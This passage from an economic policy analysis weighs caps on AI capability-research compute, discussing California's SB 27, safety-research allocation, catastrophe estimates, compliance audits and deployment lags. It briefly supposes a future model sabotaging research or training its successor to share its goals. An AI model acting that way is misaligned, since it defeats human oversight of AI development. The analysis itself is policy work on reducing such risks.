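Taking compute from research is cheaper if this factor is below about 1.34, which means c must be below 63.5 percent. The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions:

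| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5 percent |
| Research starts with 65 percent of compute | 97.4 percent |
| Elasticity of research speed is 0.3 | 98.2 percent |
| Elasticity of research speed is 1 | 41.1 percent |
| Customers may lose 34.5 percent of services instead of 11.5 percent | 106.5 percent |
| Extra compute loses value to customers more quickly (fourth root instead of square root) | 239.9 percent |

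The threshold rises if cutting research causes less delay or if cutting services hurts customers more. If the threshold is above 95 percent, cutting research costs less than cutting services no matter how much compute customers can use later, because safety research keeps the other 5 percent.

Real companies may be close to the point where research stops being the cheaper source of safety compute. With the other assumptions unchanged, taking it from research always costs less if research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, the share in Larsen and Dean's example. Anthropic's figure of at least 73 percent not used to serve paying customers supports taking it from research, but that figure includes free users and internal work, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

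If all the extra compute is taken from customer services, safety research can get a steady 14.8 percent of the company's compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. It falls to 51 percent if the company does most of the safety research early, starting with more than a third of its compute and dropping to 5 percent by the halfway point. The early plan lowers the risk further because early discoveries make every later model safer, and it can use more compute early on because services are worth less while the models are weaker. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the early plan lowers it to 14 percent.

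These results depend on risks that were assumed rather than measured, using the same judgments that underlie Gan's risk ceiling. The model also assumes that the danger ends at the last milestone. In a version where the danger continues, the chance of catastrophe under the steady plan is 99 percent.

### The harm that the cap prevents

Gan's equations use changes in each share relative to its starting value, so an assessor can apply them to Larsen and Dean's example. If safety research kept its 4 percent share of compute and customers received the rest of the freed compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 58 percent, because safety researchers would have more time. If safety research's share instead rose to 11 percent, the chance would fall to 38 percent. A cap should therefore come with a minimum share for safety research.

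The outcome depends on how productive that safety research is. With the same starting risk, the cap and the larger safety share together reduce the total hazard by 66 percent if the research is as productive as Gan assumes, 39 percent if it is half as productive, and only 1 percent if it is a tenth as productive. In the last case, slower progress keeps dangerous models in use for longer, which offsets almost all the benefit of the research.

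### Rivals and the net result

On Parrack's figures, a leading American developer could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29 percent of its present research compute. The cap in the example leaves the company with about 30 percent (19 out of 64), so the two companies would do research at about the same speed and the American lead would hold. If Chinese developers instead matched the present American pace, a six-month lead would last about 13 months.

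The cap could therefore last about a year without much risk to the American lead, but it could not safely last for many years. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

The table combines these estimates in trillions of dollars. It assumes that:

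- a life is worth $10 million, and a loss of control over AI is as bad as death for all 340 million Americans;
- the cap prevents only half as much harm as it would if China joined;
- the delay costs $2.9 trillion;
- the cap adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a loss of leadership that would cost 10 percent of GDP for ten years, or $29 trillion.

The gain to present users is too small to change any of the conclusions.

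| Risk without the cap | Safety research as productive as Gan assumes | Half as productive | A tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percent | +0.5 | −1.3 | −3.7 |
| 1 percent | +7.4 | +2.8 | −3.6 |
| 5 percent | +52 | +29 | −3.0 |

For example, at a risk of 1 percent and half of Gan's productivity, the cap lowers each American's risk by 0.39 percentage points. That reduction is worth $13.2 trillion, or $6.6 trillion without China. Subtracting $2.9 trillion for delay and $0.9 trillion for the lead from the $6.6 trillion leaves $2.8 trillion.

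Unless growth is explosive, whether the cap is worthwhile depends mainly on the productivity of safety research. At Gan's value the cap is worthwhile at all three risk levels, and at a tenth of that value it fails at all three, so an assessor with limited time should study this input first. If explosive growth makes a year's delay cost $76 trillion, the cap fails in every case in the table, though it could still pass at the much higher risks that people who expect such growth often assume.

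### What California's SB 27 has to settle

On 7 December 2026 the California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which includes a cap on research compute. The state's attorney general is one of the bill's sponsors, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The cap would begin on 1 April 2027, but the bill doesn't yet give the percentage, which determines most of the cost. In Gan's scenario, a cap of 50 percent would delay the company in the example by 1.4 months, compared with nine months for a cap of 15 percent.

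The bill would apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, including staff pay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they worry that companies could avoid it by doing research with models trained on less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Only spending on models above that threshold counts towards the $1 billion, and better algorithms make the models below it more capable every year. A developer could also let start-ups do research with its models and then buy the results.

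A percentage cap also affects companies differently. A company with many customers can use more of its chips to serve them, but one with few would have to rent out chips or leave them idle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill because of the urgency, though he would not have done so a year earlier. He mentions that Roon, a well-known commentator on AI, has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its percentage limits on compute.

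The bill measures compute in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company uses 20 new chips for research and 80 old ones for customers. Research takes 33 percent of the compute if a new chip counts as two old ones, but 20 percent if every chip counts the same. A law can prevent this discrepancy by setting one conversion table for all developers.

Someone also has to classify the work. Larsen and Dean would count anything that makes models stronger as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company would then have little reason to disguise capability research as safety work, because its competitors could use the results too. But it might keep its best methods out of safety experiments, making those experiments less useful.

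Gan's results suggest that classification deserves a lot of attention. In a test of 13 assumptions about safety research, a regulator had to choose one fixed allocation without knowing which assumption was true. In the worst case, the chance of catastrophe was 5.9 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known. Knowing whether safety work also strengthened models would have removed that gap, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it.

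For checking compliance, Larsen and Dean propose *verified compute allocation disclosures*, which work in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which type of chip, for how long, and with what model or data.
2. AI software and staff sort the jobs into capability research and other work, convert the chip-hours to a common unit, and estimate how much compute was idle.
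3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, likely errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

They think this basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. Its research would then be about 18 percent faster than the cap allows.

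SB 27 would require regular reports, but Lifland and colleagues say that independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit companies. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A $1 million daily fine adds up to $365 million a year, which a large developer might be willing to pay for faster research.

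The bill may also come too late or never take effect. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. That leaves about three months to pass the bill before the cap is due to start. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a draft federal law would override state rules on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced that draft in Congress.

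### Signs that a cap is failing

A regulator could watch for these signs:

- Models keep improving at the old pace although companies report much less capability research.
- A company's disclosures account for fewer chip-hours than its known chips could supply. The rest may be running hidden work.
- Spending on outside research or AI-generated data rises sharply after the cap begins.
- Companies train many models just below the 10²⁵ FLOP line and use them for research.
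- Auditors find that randomly chosen "safety" projects have made models stronger.
- Idle compute rises while customers still face usage limits. The cap is then imposing an immediate cost that it was supposed to avoid.

No single sign proves cheating. For example, progress might continue because researchers found a better algorithm with the compute they were allowed. The regulator could respond by lowering the cap, but only an audit would show whether the company had broken the law.

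### A cap compared with a lag

SB 27 also includes a *deployment lag*, a period during which a company may not use a new model for capability research. The company could still test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a short lag. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested nine months.

A lag slows research only to the extent that newer models make researchers more productive. The table compares a nine-month lag with the cap in the example, using the earlier formula for research speed, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45:

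| How AI changes researchers' productivity | Research speed with the lag | Research speed with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it every six months | 56 percent | 58 percent |
| Raises it by 10 percent every six months | 92 percent | 58 percent |

A lag therefore costs little if AI doesn't speed up research much, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming may accept it. The cap slows research immediately whether or not AI speeds it up. The figure for the cap is too high if AI systems do much of the research, because the cap also limits how many such systems a company can run.

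The two rules also differ in when they gain time. Under a constant cap, most of the extra time comes early, while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project expects a lag to slow progress less at first and more later, when models are more dangerous and extra time is worth more. A lag would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

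In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. They would combine the two if politics allowed, and otherwise choose whichever was much easier to pass. A lag is no easier to enforce than a cap, because auditors still have to find hidden compute and decide which uses of a model count as research. SB 27's lag also exempts models below 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could train a new model just under that threshold and use it for research the same day.
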